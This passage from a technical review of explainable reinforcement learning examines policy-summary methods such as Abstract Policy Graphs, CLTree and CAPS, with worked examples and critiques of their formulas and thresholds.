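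The crude vocabulary explains only part of this failure. "Position is high" and "velocity is low" are a limited way to describe Mountain Car, but Terra and colleagues' own method produced descriptions from the same kind of two-level predicates. It clusters the vectors and can leave out rare ones before writing the description. Averaged over the settings they tried, the resulting rules matched the agent on 75 per cent of steps in Mountain Car and 73 per cent in CartPole. APE treats a combination that occurred once the same as one that occurred a thousand times, so a few unusual steps can eliminate an otherwise good description.

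APE did produce descriptions for two other tasks:

| Task | Average number of conditions | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft | 57 | 43% |
| Tilting the antennas of mobile phone masts | 17 | 72% |

For Lunar Lander, fifty-seven conditions are far too many to keep in mind, and the rules still gave the wrong action more often than the right one. On average, about two conditions appeared under more than one action, because APE minimises each action's description separately and does nothing to prevent overlap. A listener would then be told that the agent does two different things in the same circumstances.

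Terra and colleagues' method had no better fidelity in Lunar Lander, at 41 per cent, although it needed only 24 conditions. This suggests that one yes-or-no predicate per feature is too coarse for this task, whichever algorithm uses it. These scores also don't measure how well APE works with a vocabulary chosen by someone who knows the task, which is how Hayes and Shah used it.

### The cost of a larger vocabulary

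More predicates are the obvious answer to overstatement, understatement and empty descriptions. But the exact algorithm soon becomes too slow to use them. In any merged statement, each predicate can appear as true, appear as false or be absent, so $n$ predicates allow $3^n$ statements. Boggess and colleagues give the bound on the running time, for a single agent, as

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{3^{n}}{\ln n}\right)$$

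The expression inside the brackets is about 400 for six predicates, 26,000 for ten and more than a billion for twenty. Each extra predicate nearly triples it. The selection stage is also hard. It is a set cover problem, which means covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible, and no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly.

Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, report that the 2017 method takes 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates. That is a small vocabulary, and a two-minute wait is awkward in a conversation with a robot.

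One solution is to accept a short formula rather than require the shortest. Espresso, a program that IBM researchers developed in the 1980s for circuit design, finds a short formula quickly, though a shorter one may exist. This matters little for a spoken description, where one unnecessary phrase does little harm.

Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes gave up exactness as well. Their system computes in advance which phrases are true of which states, then chooses among the phrases by integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over yes-or-no choices. It minimises

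$$\sum_j c_j x_j + L\sum_k\sum_j v_{kj}x_j \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_j u_{ij}x_j\ge 1 \text{ for every target state } i$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the description uses phrase $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is the penalty for using the phrase, for instance its length. $u_{ij}$ is 1 if phrase $j$ is true of target state $i$, and $v_{kj}$ is 1 if it is true of state $k$, which the description should exclude. The constraint requires at least one chosen phrase to be true of each target, which rules out understatement. Overstatement is possible but heavily penalized, because $L$ is a large number.

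With nearly 10,000 phrases to choose from, the program found a description within 50 seconds, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of phrases. This is a large improvement, but a phrase can be a combination of predicates, such as "in the central hallway and holding a fire extinguisher". Thirteen basic predicates already yield 8,191 combinations, so if the program has to consider all of them, its running time still grows exponentially with the number of basic predicates.

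Tabrez and colleagues' system had a different purpose from the 2017 method. It warned people in a simulated burning building about places to avoid. In one example, there are two fires in the central hallway, and they point out that Quine–McCluskey fails because no phrase describes only those two spots. Their system can still warn that the central hallway is on fire. This is an overstatement, but it sends the person out by a safe route, which is all the warning is for. Someone who asks when a robot accelerates has less use for an overstatement, and would need to know how many of the states covered by the answer are ones where the robot does something else.

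## Splitting states by their value: Abstract Policy Graphs, 2019

Hayes and Shah's system described only the states that a user asked about. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a graph that would show people the whole policy at once. Their Abstract Policy Graph is a policy graph in which each node has a single action. An algorithm groups states into nodes using the agent's policy and value function, which a trained agent usually has already.

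Ideally, two states would share a node if the agent would then act similarly from both. Checking this directly would mean averaging over every possible future of every state. Topin and Veloso instead group two states if the agent takes the same action in both and its expected future reward is about the same, which takes less computation to check.

### A small factory

The test task for Abstract Policy Graphs was PrereqWorld, a simplified production task designed for the purpose. The agent has to make item 1. Some items require others as prerequisites, and making an item normally uses these up. The agent can hold at most one item of each kind, so a state is a list of yes-or-no features, each recording whether the agent holds that kind of item. There is one action per item, and trying to make an item without its prerequisites has no effect. Every step gives a reward of −1 except the last, which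 gives 0.

In their four-item illustration, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Item 2 is a distraction. An agent that starts with nothing must make item 4, use it to make item 3, make another item 4, and then make item 1. Without discounting, the best policy and its values are:

| Items held (ignoring item 2) | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Make item 4 | −3 |
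| 4 | Make item 3 | −2 |
| 3 | Make item 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | Make item 1 | 0 |

### Sorting, splitting and counting

The algorithm starts from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It first discards every transition in which the finished policy would have acted differently, so the transitions can come from training, when the policy was still changing. It then groups the remaining transitions by action.

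Next, it measures how much each feature matters to the value within each group. The measure comes from Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, who designed it to show which features matter to a trained predictor of any kind. For a yes-or-no feature $f$ and a group $c$, it is

$$I_f(c)=(q_0-q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of the group's states with the feature off and on, respectively, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the group in each case.

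Suppose a group has four states. Two have the feature off and a value of −4, and two have it on and a value of −1. The importance is $(-4+1)\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=-1.5$. It is negative because the value is higher with the feature on, but only the magnitude matters for splitting. Topin and Veloso used a threshold of 1 for PrereqWorld, so the algorithm would split this group by whether the feature is on.

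At each step, the algorithm finds the feature with the highest importance in any group and splits that group on that feature. It then recalculates the importances in the two new groups, and repeats until no importance in any group exceeds the threshold. The feature used for a split has the same value throughout each new group, so it can't cause another split there. A transition can therefore go through at most as many splits as there are features. Each split requires one calculation per feature, so the running time grows with the square of the number of features and in proportion to the number of transitions. This is much slower growth than in Hayes and Shah's method.

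Finally, the algorithm counts the transitions between groups to get the edge probabilities. Transitions that finish the task lead to a special end node. (CAPS later reused this counting step.)

Because the algorithm sorts by action first, a reader who knows which node the agent is in always knows its next action. However, the reader may need the action to identify the node, because the action is part of the node's definition. For example, the predicates "on the right slope" and "moving" could not separate the two Mountain Car states at rest near the flag. An Abstract Policy Graph puts them in different nodes, but the features are the same in both, so a reader has to query the policy for its action to find out which node a car is in. The graph is more informative about what happens after that action.

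### What the threshold allows

Topin and Veloso interpret a feature's importance as the expected change in value when the feature switches from off to on. They therefore set the threshold to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Under this interpretation, switching any one feature of a state in a finished group should change the state's value by less than the threshold.

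The formula doesn't support this reading. Zien and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no feature the measure equals the rise of a fitted straight line over one standard deviation of the feature. If off is 0 and on is 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_0p_1}$, which is at most one half. Switching the feature covers at least two standard deviations, so the difference between the two averages is always at least twice the importance. With a threshold of 1, a group can stay whole despite these differences:

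| Share of the group with the feature on | Largest difference in average value without a split |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 3.33 |
| 1% | 10.05 |
| 0.1% | 31.64 |

For example, a feature that is on in 1 per cent of a group's states and changes the value by 10 has an importance of $10\times\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}=0.995$. This is just under the threshold, so the algorithm doesn't split on the feature, and the summary can leave out a condition that greatly changes the value.

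This can only happen if the agent takes the same action with and without the rare condition, since otherwise the first sort would have separated the states. So the graph won't omit a rare emergency in which the agent brakes instead of accelerating, but it may omit one in which the agent acts as usual while its expected reward collapses, which a supervisor would probably want to know about. Later splits sometimes bring such a condition back, because a feature rare in a large group may be common in a smaller one. The shares also depend on how the transitions were collected, so different recordings of the same policy can produce different graphs.

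Removing the square root would bring the threshold closer to its intended meaning, but a single odd state could then split a group, and the graph might become too large to read. Weighting by frequency is a reasonable way to keep the graph small, although it doesn't put a fixed limit on the differences within a node.

Even without the square root, differences can cancel out because the measure compares averages. Suppose a machine has two switches, and the value is −1 when they match and −5 when they don't. If all four combinations are equally common, the average value is −3 whether the first switch is on or off, and the same is true of the second. Both switches therefore have zero importance, and the algorithm won't split the group at any threshold, even though flipping either switch changes the value by 4.

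### Predicting several steps ahead

To predict further ahead, Topin and Veloso assume that the next node depends only on the current node. This is the Markov assumption applied to groups of states. If $P$ is the table of transition probabilities between nodes and the row vector $\mu_t$ gives the probability of being in each node at time $t$, the prediction for $n$ steps later is

$$\mu_{t+n}=\mu_t P^n$$

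The assumption can fail even if the original task satisfies it, because a node doesn't record which of its states the agent is in. It holds exactly if every state in a node has the same probability of moving to each of the other nodes.

In the four-item factory, the published rule fails to separate two situations in which the agent makes item 4. The value is −3 when the agent holds nothing and −1 when it holds item 3. The difference is 2, so the importance of holding item 3 is at most 1, however often each situation was recorded. The rule splits a node only if the importance is above the threshold, so both situations stay in one node. If they are equally common in the recording, the graph gives a 50 per cent chance each that the agent makes item 3 or item 1 next.

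In fact, an agent that starts with nothing always makes items 4, 3, 4 and 1, in that order. But the graph gives the correct second and third actions a probability of 50 per cent each, and the correct fourth action 25 per cent. The graph does not record that the agent holds item 3 when it returns to the "make item 4" node. With a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm would split that node, and the graph would be a line of four nodes that predicts every action correctly.

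Topin and Veloso nevertheless report consistently correct predictions for deterministic versions of PrereqWorld with 15 items, and every edge in their eight-item example has a probability of 1. Either such merges were rare in the instances they generated, or their program's stopping rule differed slightly from the published one.

They also tested stochastic versions, in which each prerequisite has some chance of surviving when the agent uses it. They built the graphs from half of the states in which the task was unfinished, then compared the predicted distribution of actions with the true one at increasing distances. Accuracy fell gradually with the number of steps, even when prerequisites rarely survived. Topin and Veloso attribute the decline to the averaging of transition probabilities within a node and conclude that the Markov assumption is reasonable. That seems fair for PrereqWorld,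 but the grouping rule doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. Two states can share an action and a value and still lead to different places, for instance if each is five steps from the finish by a different route. Walsh and colleagues distinguish grouping by best action and value from abstraction that preserves the one-step model, meaning the immediate rewards and transitions. Multi-step prediction needs something closer to the latter, at least for the actions the policy takes.

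### Which features matter in a state

The splits also provide a local explanation, since the algorithm can list the features it split on to form any given state's node. Topin and Veloso call these the relevant features. They say that changing one of them would make the agent treat the state differently, while the agent ignores changes in the others.

To test the lists, they built graphs from only some of the unfinished states in 15-item instances and compared each list with a ground truth computed for that instance. The method correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93 per cent of the time with 10 per cent of the states, and 98.7 per cent of the time with 80 per cent of the states, in both deterministic and stochastic versions. They attributed the remaining errors to the order of the splits, since the algorithm always splits on the most important feature available and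 never revises an earlier split.

The method evidently generalises beyond the states it was given, but these percentages measure accuracy on single features, and an explanation covers all 15. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 93 per cent per feature would make the whole list correct only about a third of the time, and 98.7 per cent would make it correct about 82 per cent of the time. The paper also gives no simple baseline. If only three of the 15 features mattered in a typical state, a program that called every feature unimportant would score 80 per cent.

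The claim that the agent is oblivious to the other features is too strong. In the four-item factory, the agent makes item 1 only when it holds items 3 and 4. Every state in that group has a value of 0, so no feature has any importance, the algorithm makes no split, and the list of relevant features is empty. Yet losing either item would change the agent's action. In their eight-item example, Topin and Veloso correctly describe such a node as the states in which items 2 and 3, the prerequisites of item 1 in that instance, are present. The splits alone can't have produced this description, but a check for features that are constant across the group would supply it. Any description of a node needs such a check, because the first sort often makes the features that determine the action constant.

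### Graph size and the choice of test

To see how the graph grows with the task, Topin and Veloso varied PrereqWorld from 5 items to 30, which raises the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They suggest that the graph's size depends much more on how many actions the agent needs to finish than on the number of states.

The design of the test favours this result. Instances were generated so that the expected number of actions stayed within 10 per cent of twice the number of items. Going from 5 items to 30 therefore multiplied the number of states by more than 33 million but made the task only about six times as long. PrereqWorld also suits descriptions based on yes-or-no features. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) used a seven-item version to test a method for training decision-tree policies.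 With one of the training algorithms, trees about four questions deep earned the best possible reward. A graph might be much larger for a task in which the right action depends on many features at once. McCalmon and colleagues warn that the graphs can quickly become too large in bigger environments and for stochastic policies.

The small graphs also took a lot of data to build. The recorded sample had half as many transitions as there were unfinished states, or about 268 million for the largest instances. The test of relevant features suggests a smaller sample might have been enough, but Topin and Veloso didn't report how graph size or multi-step prediction changes with less data.

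### From factory items to other agents

The method is meant for agents that use neural networks, but none of the tests involved one. Topin and Veloso computed the policies and values by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its successors until the values stop changing. This gives essentially exact values for PrereqWorld. A neural network's estimates contain errors, which the splitting algorithm cannot distinguish from real differences. If a network overestimates the value of states with a certain feature, the algorithm may split on that feature unnecessarily. It may also leave states together that lead to very different rewards if the network's estimates don't reflect the difference, as apparently happened with rescued divers for the DQN in Seaquest.

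The algorithm also requires a deterministic policy, since it sorts each state under a single action. If a PPO agent accelerates left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent in the same state, that state has no obvious place in the first sort. For stochastic policies, Topin and Veloso suggest averaging the action probabilities within a node, but they didn't develop or test this.

Someone has to convert numeric features such as position and velocity into yes-or-no features before the algorithm runs, for example whether the car is to the right of −0.5. The agent can still use the original numbers, but the algorithm can split only at the cut-offs it has been given. If the value changes sharply at −0.3 and there is no cut-off nearby, the graph can't show where the change happens. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani and colleagues, 2022), which Topin and Veloso co-wrote,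 lists this conversion as an assumption that future work could relax.

Each node in the published graphs shows only an identifier and an action. The features that define the node are listed separately as values, which are easy to read if feature 3 means "item 3 is present" but not if it is an arbitrary cut-off on a sensor reading. McCalmon and colleagues object that, without natural-language descriptions, a reader can't interpret such a graph beyond its shape. Topin and Veloso acknowledged that non-experts would need a better presentation and said they were running a user study of different formats, but their paper doesn't include any results from it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the evidence for the graph's interpretability was computational, based on how the graph's size grows.

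## Clustering recorded states with a decision tree: CLTree and CAPS

An Abstract Policy Graph needs yes-or-no features and a deterministic policy, and a PPO agent in Mountain Car has neither. To cover such agents, McCalmon and colleagues built CAPS around CLTree (short for "cluster tree"), a general-purpose clustering algorithm that works directly on numbers. Liu, Xia and Yu introduced CLTree in *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction* (2000).

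### Clustering as classification

A decision tree sorts data points by a series of threshold questions, such as "is the position below −0.5?". It normally learns these questions from labelled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", by looking for the thresholds that best separate the labels. Recorded states have no labels, so CLTree labels them all Y and compares them with artificial points, labelled N, that are spread uniformly over the whole space. Y points outnumber N points where the recorded states bunch together, and empty regions contain only N points. A tree that separates Y from N therefore also finds the clusters.

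Decision trees commonly choose their cuts by information gain, the amount by which a cut reduces uncertainty about the labels. If a region has $n$ points, and a cut divides it into a left part with $n_L$ points and a right part with $n_R$, the gain is

$$H-\left(\frac{n_L}{n}H_L+\frac{n_R}{n}H_R\right),\qquad H=-p_Y\log_2 p_Y-p_N\log_2 p_N$$

Here $p_Y$ and $p_N$ are the shares of real and artificial points. $H$ is the same kind of entropy as policy entropy, but it measures the mix of labels, in bits.

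Suppose eight real points lie evenly between 0 and 2 on a single feature, and eight artificial points cover the range from 0 to 10. Half the points have each label, so the entropy is 1 bit. A cut at 2 puts all eight real points on the left, along with a fifth of the artificial ones, or 1.6 points. The entropy on that side is about 0.65 bits. The right side has only artificial points, so its entropy is 0. The gain is

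$$1-\frac{9.6}{16}\times 0.65-\frac{6.4}{16}\times 0\approx 0.61\text{ bits}$$

A cut at 1, through the middle of the group, gains about 0.15 bits, and a cut at 5, in the empty part, gains about 0.31 bits.

The example can have 1.6 artificial points because CLTree calculates the expected number in each region without generating any points. A region that covers a fifth of the range should contain a fifth of them. Generating the points would also be impractical, because the number needed to fill the space evenly grows exponentially with the number of features.

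The result depends on the range of the artificial points. If they covered only 0 to 2, the real points would be no denser than the artificial ones anywhere, and no cut would gain much. A single stray point can therefore change the clusters if a program takes the range of each feature from the data.

### Looking ahead and pruning

Choosing cuts by information gain alone tends to split clusters. Suppose there are ten real points, eight between 0 and 2 and the others at 4 and 6, and ten artificial points spread evenly from 0 to 10. The cut with the highest gain, 0.28 bits, is at 2, and it separates the points at 4 and 6 from the other eight. A cut just past 6 would keep all ten real points together, but it gains only 0.24 bits.

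CLTree makes a provisional cut at 2, then finds the best cut on the sparser side, which here is at 6. It then compares the regions on either side of the new cut by their relative density, the number of real points divided by the number of artificial ones. This is 2/4 between 2 and 6, and 0 beyond 6, so CLTree moves the boundary to 6 and keeps the real points between 2 and 6 in the group. (If the region between the two cuts had been the emptier one, there would probably be another cluster beyond it, and CLTree would make a third trial cut.) With several features, CLTree does this for each one and picks the cut that borders the emptiest region. *Interpretable Clustering using Unsupervised Binary Trees* (2011) describes this use of relative density as a new purity function, adapted to finding dense and sparse regions.

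The algorithm then repeats the procedure inside each part. As Woo and Lee note in *FINDIT*, this usually produces too many regions, so pruning and merging have to follow. One setting is the minimum number of real points a region must contain to count as interesting, and raising it gives fewer, larger clusters. Another is how dense neighbouring regions must be for CLTree to join them. The results are sensitive to both settings. Castin (2017), in *Clustering with Decision Trees*, adds that a person can prune the tree by eye in a dedicated interface, and that two regions can merge if they meet along one feature and overlap on all the others.

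Each cut is a threshold on one feature, so every region is a box. This makes a cluster easy to describe, for example as "position below −0.7 and velocity below 0.01". But a curved or diagonal group needs several boxes. Mountain Car produces curved groups because the car's position and velocity trace loops around the valley floor as it swings back and forth.

### What CAPS records

CAPS needs very little data. It records fewer than 500 time steps of the finished policy, possibly over several episodes. The example command that McCalmon and colleagues give with their released code summarises a Mountain Car agent from three episodes. For each time step, CAPS stores five things:

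| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | Clustering, and later the labels |
| Action $a_t$ | Clustering, and the actions on the edges |
| Value $v(s_t)$, as the agent estimates it | Clustering, and the choice of tree height |
| Policy entropy $H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))$ | Marking nodes as critical |
| Next state $s_{t+1}$ | Transition probabilities |

The list doesn't include the reward, which will matter for the choice of height.

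CLTree finds regions where data points are dense, and the density of points in a trajectory depends largely on how long the agent stays in each region. CAPS records one state per time step, so a car moving at 0.005 leaves ten times as many points on a stretch of road as a car moving at 0.05. The car is slowest where it turns round on a slope and fastest at the valley floor, so turning points will tend to form clusters and fast passages the gaps between them. This is reasonable for a summary of where the agent spends its time, but CLTree can treat a brief, decisive moment as empty space.

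### Why the clusters include actions and values

McCalmon and colleagues point out that similar states don't always lead to similar actions or have similar values, so they give CLTree each state's action and value as well as its features. For example, the two cars at rest near the flag, at 0.45 and 0.37, have almost the same features, but their values are far apart, so a cut on value can separate them.

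Adding the action lets the tree separate states by action but doesn't ensure that it will. CLTree makes a cut because real points are denser on one side, whether or not the cut helps a reader predict the action. Suppose the agent accelerates left in half of the recorded states and right in the other half, while the artificial points use all three actions equally. A cut between "left" and the other two actions gains only about 0.02 bits, compared with 0.61 for the cut at the edge of the group above, so the tree may make it late or not at all. Sorting the states by action first, as Topin and Veloso do, avoids this problem but requires a deterministic policy.

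A boundary between nodes can depend on the value or the action, so someone may have to query the agent to find out which node a state is in, as with an Abstract Policy Graph.

### Why a tree instead of k-means

McCalmon and colleagues chose CLTree over k-means, and over the modified k-means of Zahavy and colleagues, because a tree lets the user control the size of the graph. Each cut divides one group into two, so a user can move up the tree to merge groups or down to split them, and can see exactly how each node in a coarse graph breaks up in a finer one. With k-means, going from six clusters to seven requires running the algorithm again, and a new cluster may combine parts of several old ones.

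The height gives fairly coarse control over the number of groups, though. A tree of height $l$, with at most $l$ questions between the top and any group, has up to $2^l$ groups. One more level can double that number, say from 16 to 32, whereas k-means can produce any number in between. Cutting every branch at the same height also ignores CLTree's density-based pruning rules, so one branch may end with a group that should be split further, while another splits a group that should have stayed whole.

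Trees also have the advantage that they don't depend on the units of the features. If a feature is rescaled, the artificial points rescale with it, and a threshold can still divide the points in the same way. K-means uses distances, which depend on scale. In Mountain Car, undiscounted state values can run from 0 to about −200, so k-means on the raw numbers would group states almost entirely by value.

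It is less clear whether trees find better groups. Several tree-based clustering methods developed by Castin made more errors than existing techniques on images of handwritten digits. This is only weak evidence against CLTree, because Castin's methods don't use artificial points and images have many more features than Mountain Car states. Woo and Lee raise the more direct concern that papers on CLTree and its early rivals had not reported how well the methods cope with noise.

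### From clusters to a graph

CAPS makes each cluster a node and counts transitions much as Topin and Veloso did, but it puts the actions on the edges instead of the nodes, because a node may now contain several actions. The transition probability $P^*(c,c_i)$ is again the share of recorded steps from cluster $c$ that lead to cluster $c_i$.

As an invented example, suppose a car is six steps from the finish. It accelerates left for two steps and right for four, and each step gives a reward of −1. Without discounting, the six states have values of −6, −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1. Suppose CLTree puts the first three states in one node and the last three in another. The car accelerates left twice within the first node, then accelerates right and moves to the second. The graph therefore has an edge from the first node back to itself, marked "left, 67 per cent", and an edge to the second node, marked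 "right, 33 per cent".

With so little data, the percentages are rough. If 500 steps are spread evenly over 20 nodes, each node has 25. A probability of 50 per cent then has a standard error of 10 percentage points if the steps are independent. Consecutive steps of one trajectory aren't independent, so the real error is probably larger. A transition that happens once in a hundred visits will probably be missing. Recording more steps would be easy in a simulator and would help with both problems.

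CAPS also highlights critical nodes, where the agent's policy suggests that the choice of action matters. It averages the policy entropy over the states in each node and marks the nodes with the lowest tenth of averages. Because this cutoff is relative, some node will usually be marked even if the agent has no strong preference anywhere. For DQN agents, CAPS replaces entropy with the difference between the highest and lowest $Q$ estimates in a state, which is closer to a measure of how much the choice matters. This difference is large in critical states, so the rule has to mark the highest tenth for these agents.

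Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, later labelled each node with how long the agent will take to reach the goal from there and how likely it is to fail. Readers can use these numbers to judge how well the agent is doing. The original graph leaves this information out, even though CAPS uses values to form the clusters.

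### Choosing the height

A user who knows nothing about decision trees will have no idea which height to choose, so CAPS makes a suggestion. It builds the clusters $C_l$ for each height $l$ and picks the height that minimises

$$\zeta(C_l)+\frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c\in C_l}H(\Pi(c))+\alpha|C_l|$$

where $|C_l|$ is the number of clusters. The last term penalises large graphs, and the number $\alpha$ sets how heavily.

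In the middle term, $\Pi(c)$ is the cluster policy, the share of states in $c$ in which the agent takes each action. Its entropy $H(\Pi(c))$, computed with natural logarithms, is 0 if the agent takes the same action in every state in $c$. This entropy differs from the policy entropy that CAPS records, which describes the agent's preferences in a single state. An agent can be certain of its action in every state and still have a mixed cluster policy if it takes different actions in different states in the cluster.

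The first term, $\zeta$, is the value score:

$$\zeta(C_l)=\frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c\in C_l}\left(V_{gt}(c)-V_{est}(c)\right)^2,\qquad V_{est}(c)=\gamma\sum_{c_i\in C_l}P^*(c,c_i)\,V_{gt}(c_i)$$

$V_{gt}(c)$, which the paper calls the ground-truth value, is the average of the agent's own value estimates over the states in $c$. $V_{est}(c)$ is the value the graph predicts for $c$ from the values of the nodes the agent goes to next. If the two are close, the graph's transitions fit the agent's values. This checks the transitions only indirectly, because sending the agent to the wrong node doesn't change $V_{est}(c)$ if that node has the same average value as the right one.

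For the six-step example, we set $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, and give the finish a value of 0 without counting it as a node. In the two-node graph, the first node has an average value of −5 and the second −2. The predicted value is $\frac23(-5)+\frac13(-2)=-4$ for the first node, a squared error of 1, and $\frac23(-2)+\frac13(0)=-1.33$ for the second, a squared error of 0.44. The value score is the average of these errors, 0.72. The first node has two left actions and one right, an entropy of 0.64. The second has only right actions, an entropy of 0, so the mean entropy is 0.32.

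A finer tree might group the states in pairs, giving three nodes that each now have a single action. Their average values are −5.5, −3.5 and −1.5, and the graph predicts −4.5, −2.5 and −0.75.

| | Two nodes | Three nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Value score | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Mean entropy of the cluster policy | 0.32 | 0 |
| Size penalty | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.24 | 1.15 |

CAPS would choose three nodes, because the clearer actions outweigh the extra node. That seems right, but oddly, the finer graph has a worse value score. McCalmon and colleagues justify the size penalty by arguing that errors fall as the number of clusters grows.

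### The missing reward

The cause is that the printed formula for $V_{est}$ includes only the discounted value of what follows a state, while the state's value also includes the reward for the next step. In Mountain Car, every step gives a reward of −1, so even a perfect grouping with perfect value estimates has a difference of −1 between $V_{gt}$ and $V_{est}$ in every node, and its value score is 1 instead of 0.

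A constant error of 1 would do no harm, since it would add the same amount at every height. But the missing reward also interacts with real errors. Let $e$ be a node's error when the formula includes the average reward $r$. The printed formula then gives a squared error of

$$(e+r)^2=e^2+2er+r^2$$

If $e$ and $r$ have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and a grouping mistake improves the score. This happens in the second node of the two-node graph, where $e$ is 0.33 and $r$ is −1. In the six-step example, the printed value score gets steadily worse as the graph gets more accurate. It is 0.34 for a single node covering the whole trip, 0.72 for two nodes, 0.85 for three, and 1 for six nodes with one state each. With the reward included, the scores are 0.17, 0.06, 0.02 and 0, improving as expected.

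The omission is probably more than a misprint. The five recorded items don't include the reward, and in their instructions for adding a new task to the code, McCalmon and colleagues ask the user to supply the dataset "specified in the paper". A program with only that dataset has no rewards to add. The effect will vary by task. In Blackjack, another of their test tasks, the reward comes only at the end of a hand, so the formula is wrong only for the final transitions.

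### The effect of reward units

The three terms of the objective are also on different scales. With three actions, the mean entropy can't exceed 1.10, but the value score grows with the square of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every value by 10 and the value score by 100, while the agent's best policy stays the same. The table shows the total objective for the six-step example before and after this change, using both the printed formula and the formula with the reward put back. Of these three graphs, CAPS would choose the one with the lowest total in each row.

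| Formula | Reward per step | Two nodes | Three nodes | Six nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | −1 | 1.24 | **1.15** | 1.60 |
| As printed | −10 | **72.7** | 85.7 | 100.6 |
| Reward included | −1 | 0.57 | **0.32** | 0.60 |
| Reward included | −10 | 6.07 | 2.38 | **0.60** |

With the printed formula, the larger rewards change the choice from three nodes to two, and the first node now mixes left and right. With the corrected formula, they change it from three nodes to six, because the value score outweighs the size penalty. The agent's behaviour hasn't changed in either case. A developer could compensate by choosing a new $\alpha$ for every task, but the objective was meant to spare users such decisions. The instructions for the code don't mention rescaling, so unless the program does it internally, the suggested height depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

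Zahavy and colleagues, whose work inspired the value score, avoid both problems with their value mean square error. It includes the reward and divides by the size of the value estimates, so multiplying all rewards by 10 does not change it. To do the same, CAPS would only have to record one more number per time step.

The mean entropy also has a weakness, because it counts every cluster equally, whatever its size. Suppose a cluster has 400 states, and the agent accelerates left in half of them and right in the other half. Its entropy is 0.69. If the tree splits off three single states, each has an entropy of 0, and the mean falls to about 0.17. With $\alpha=0.1$, the three extra nodes add only 0.30 to the size penalty, so these two terms favour the larger graph, although a reader still can't predict the action in 397 of the 400 states. Weighting each cluster by its number of states would prevent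 this. The entropy would then hardly change, so the two terms would favour the smaller graph.

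## Turning clusters into sentences in CAPS

After CAPS selects a tree height, each node is a set of recorded states. McCalmon and colleagues label the nodes with the user's predicates because CLTree's boundaries, such as "position below −0.7 and velocity below 0.01", are exact but mean little to someone who doesn't know the task's coordinates. They started from Hayes and Shah's method, dropped the slow exact minimisation, and allowed a label to be false of some states in its node.

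### The labelling rule

Besides writing the predicates, the user sorts them into groups in which no two predicates can be true of the same state. Mountain Car has two such groups:

| Position | Velocity |
|---|---|
| At the bottom | Not moving |
| On the left slope | Moving left slowly |
| On the right slope | Moving right slowly |
| High up on the left slope | Moving left quickly |
| High up on the right slope | Moving right quickly |

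"On the left slope" has to mean only the lower part of the slope, because otherwise a car high up on the left would satisfy two position predicates.

CAPS tests every predicate on every state in a cluster and keeps those that are true in more than a share $\beta$ of the states. It then chooses a connective for each pair of predicates it has kept. Two predicates from the same group get "or". For two predicates from different groups, CAPS computes the Pearson correlation, which for yes-or-no predicates is

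$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}-p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of states in which each predicate is true, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which both are. The correlation is 0 if the predicates are independent and 1 if they are always true in the same states. CAPS joins the predicates with "and" if the correlation exceeds a threshold $\delta$, and with "or" otherwise.

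As an invented example, take a cluster of 20 Mountain Car states:

| | Moving right slowly | Moving left slowly | Not moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bottom | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| On the left slope | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| On the right slope | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With $\beta=0.25$, CAPS drops "on the right slope" (10 per cent) and "not moving" (15 per cent) and keeps the other four predicates. The correlation between "on the left slope" and "moving right slowly" is 0.50, and that between "at the bottom" and "moving left slowly" is 0.25. The other two correlations between position and velocity are about −0.3. With $\delta=0.2$, CAPS joins two of the six pairs with "and" and the other four with "or".

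It isn't obvious what sentence this should produce, because the rule has given six connectives and joining four phrases in a row takes only three. The published pseudocode adds each pair to the label in turn, without brackets. One sensible reading is "on the left slope and moving right slowly, or at the bottom and moving left slowly", which is true of 11 of the 20 states. Another is "at the bottom or on the left slope, and moving slowly to the right or left", which is true of 16.

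### How much the frequency threshold lets through

McCalmon and colleagues don't give the values of $\beta$ and $\delta$ that they used, but one of their published labels puts a limit on $\beta$. It describes the cart in CartPole as "either moving left or right". No state satisfies both predicates, so the two shares add up to at most 100 per cent, and both can exceed $\beta$ only if $\beta$ is below one half.

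With a threshold that low, a label can be false for most of the states in its node. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3 and the five position predicates are true in 31, 29, 20, 15 and 5 per cent of the states. Only the most common predicate passes the threshold. If that predicate is "at the bottom", it goes into the node's label, although the car is somewhere else in 69 per cent of the states.

A label can be empty if the threshold $\beta$ is too high, although McCalmon and colleagues write that the threshold guarantees the user at least some relevant description. If a cluster's states are spread evenly across the five positions and across the five velocities, every share is 20 per cent, and any $\beta$ of 0.2 or more leaves the label empty. A lower threshold would put all ten phrases in the label, which is no more useful.

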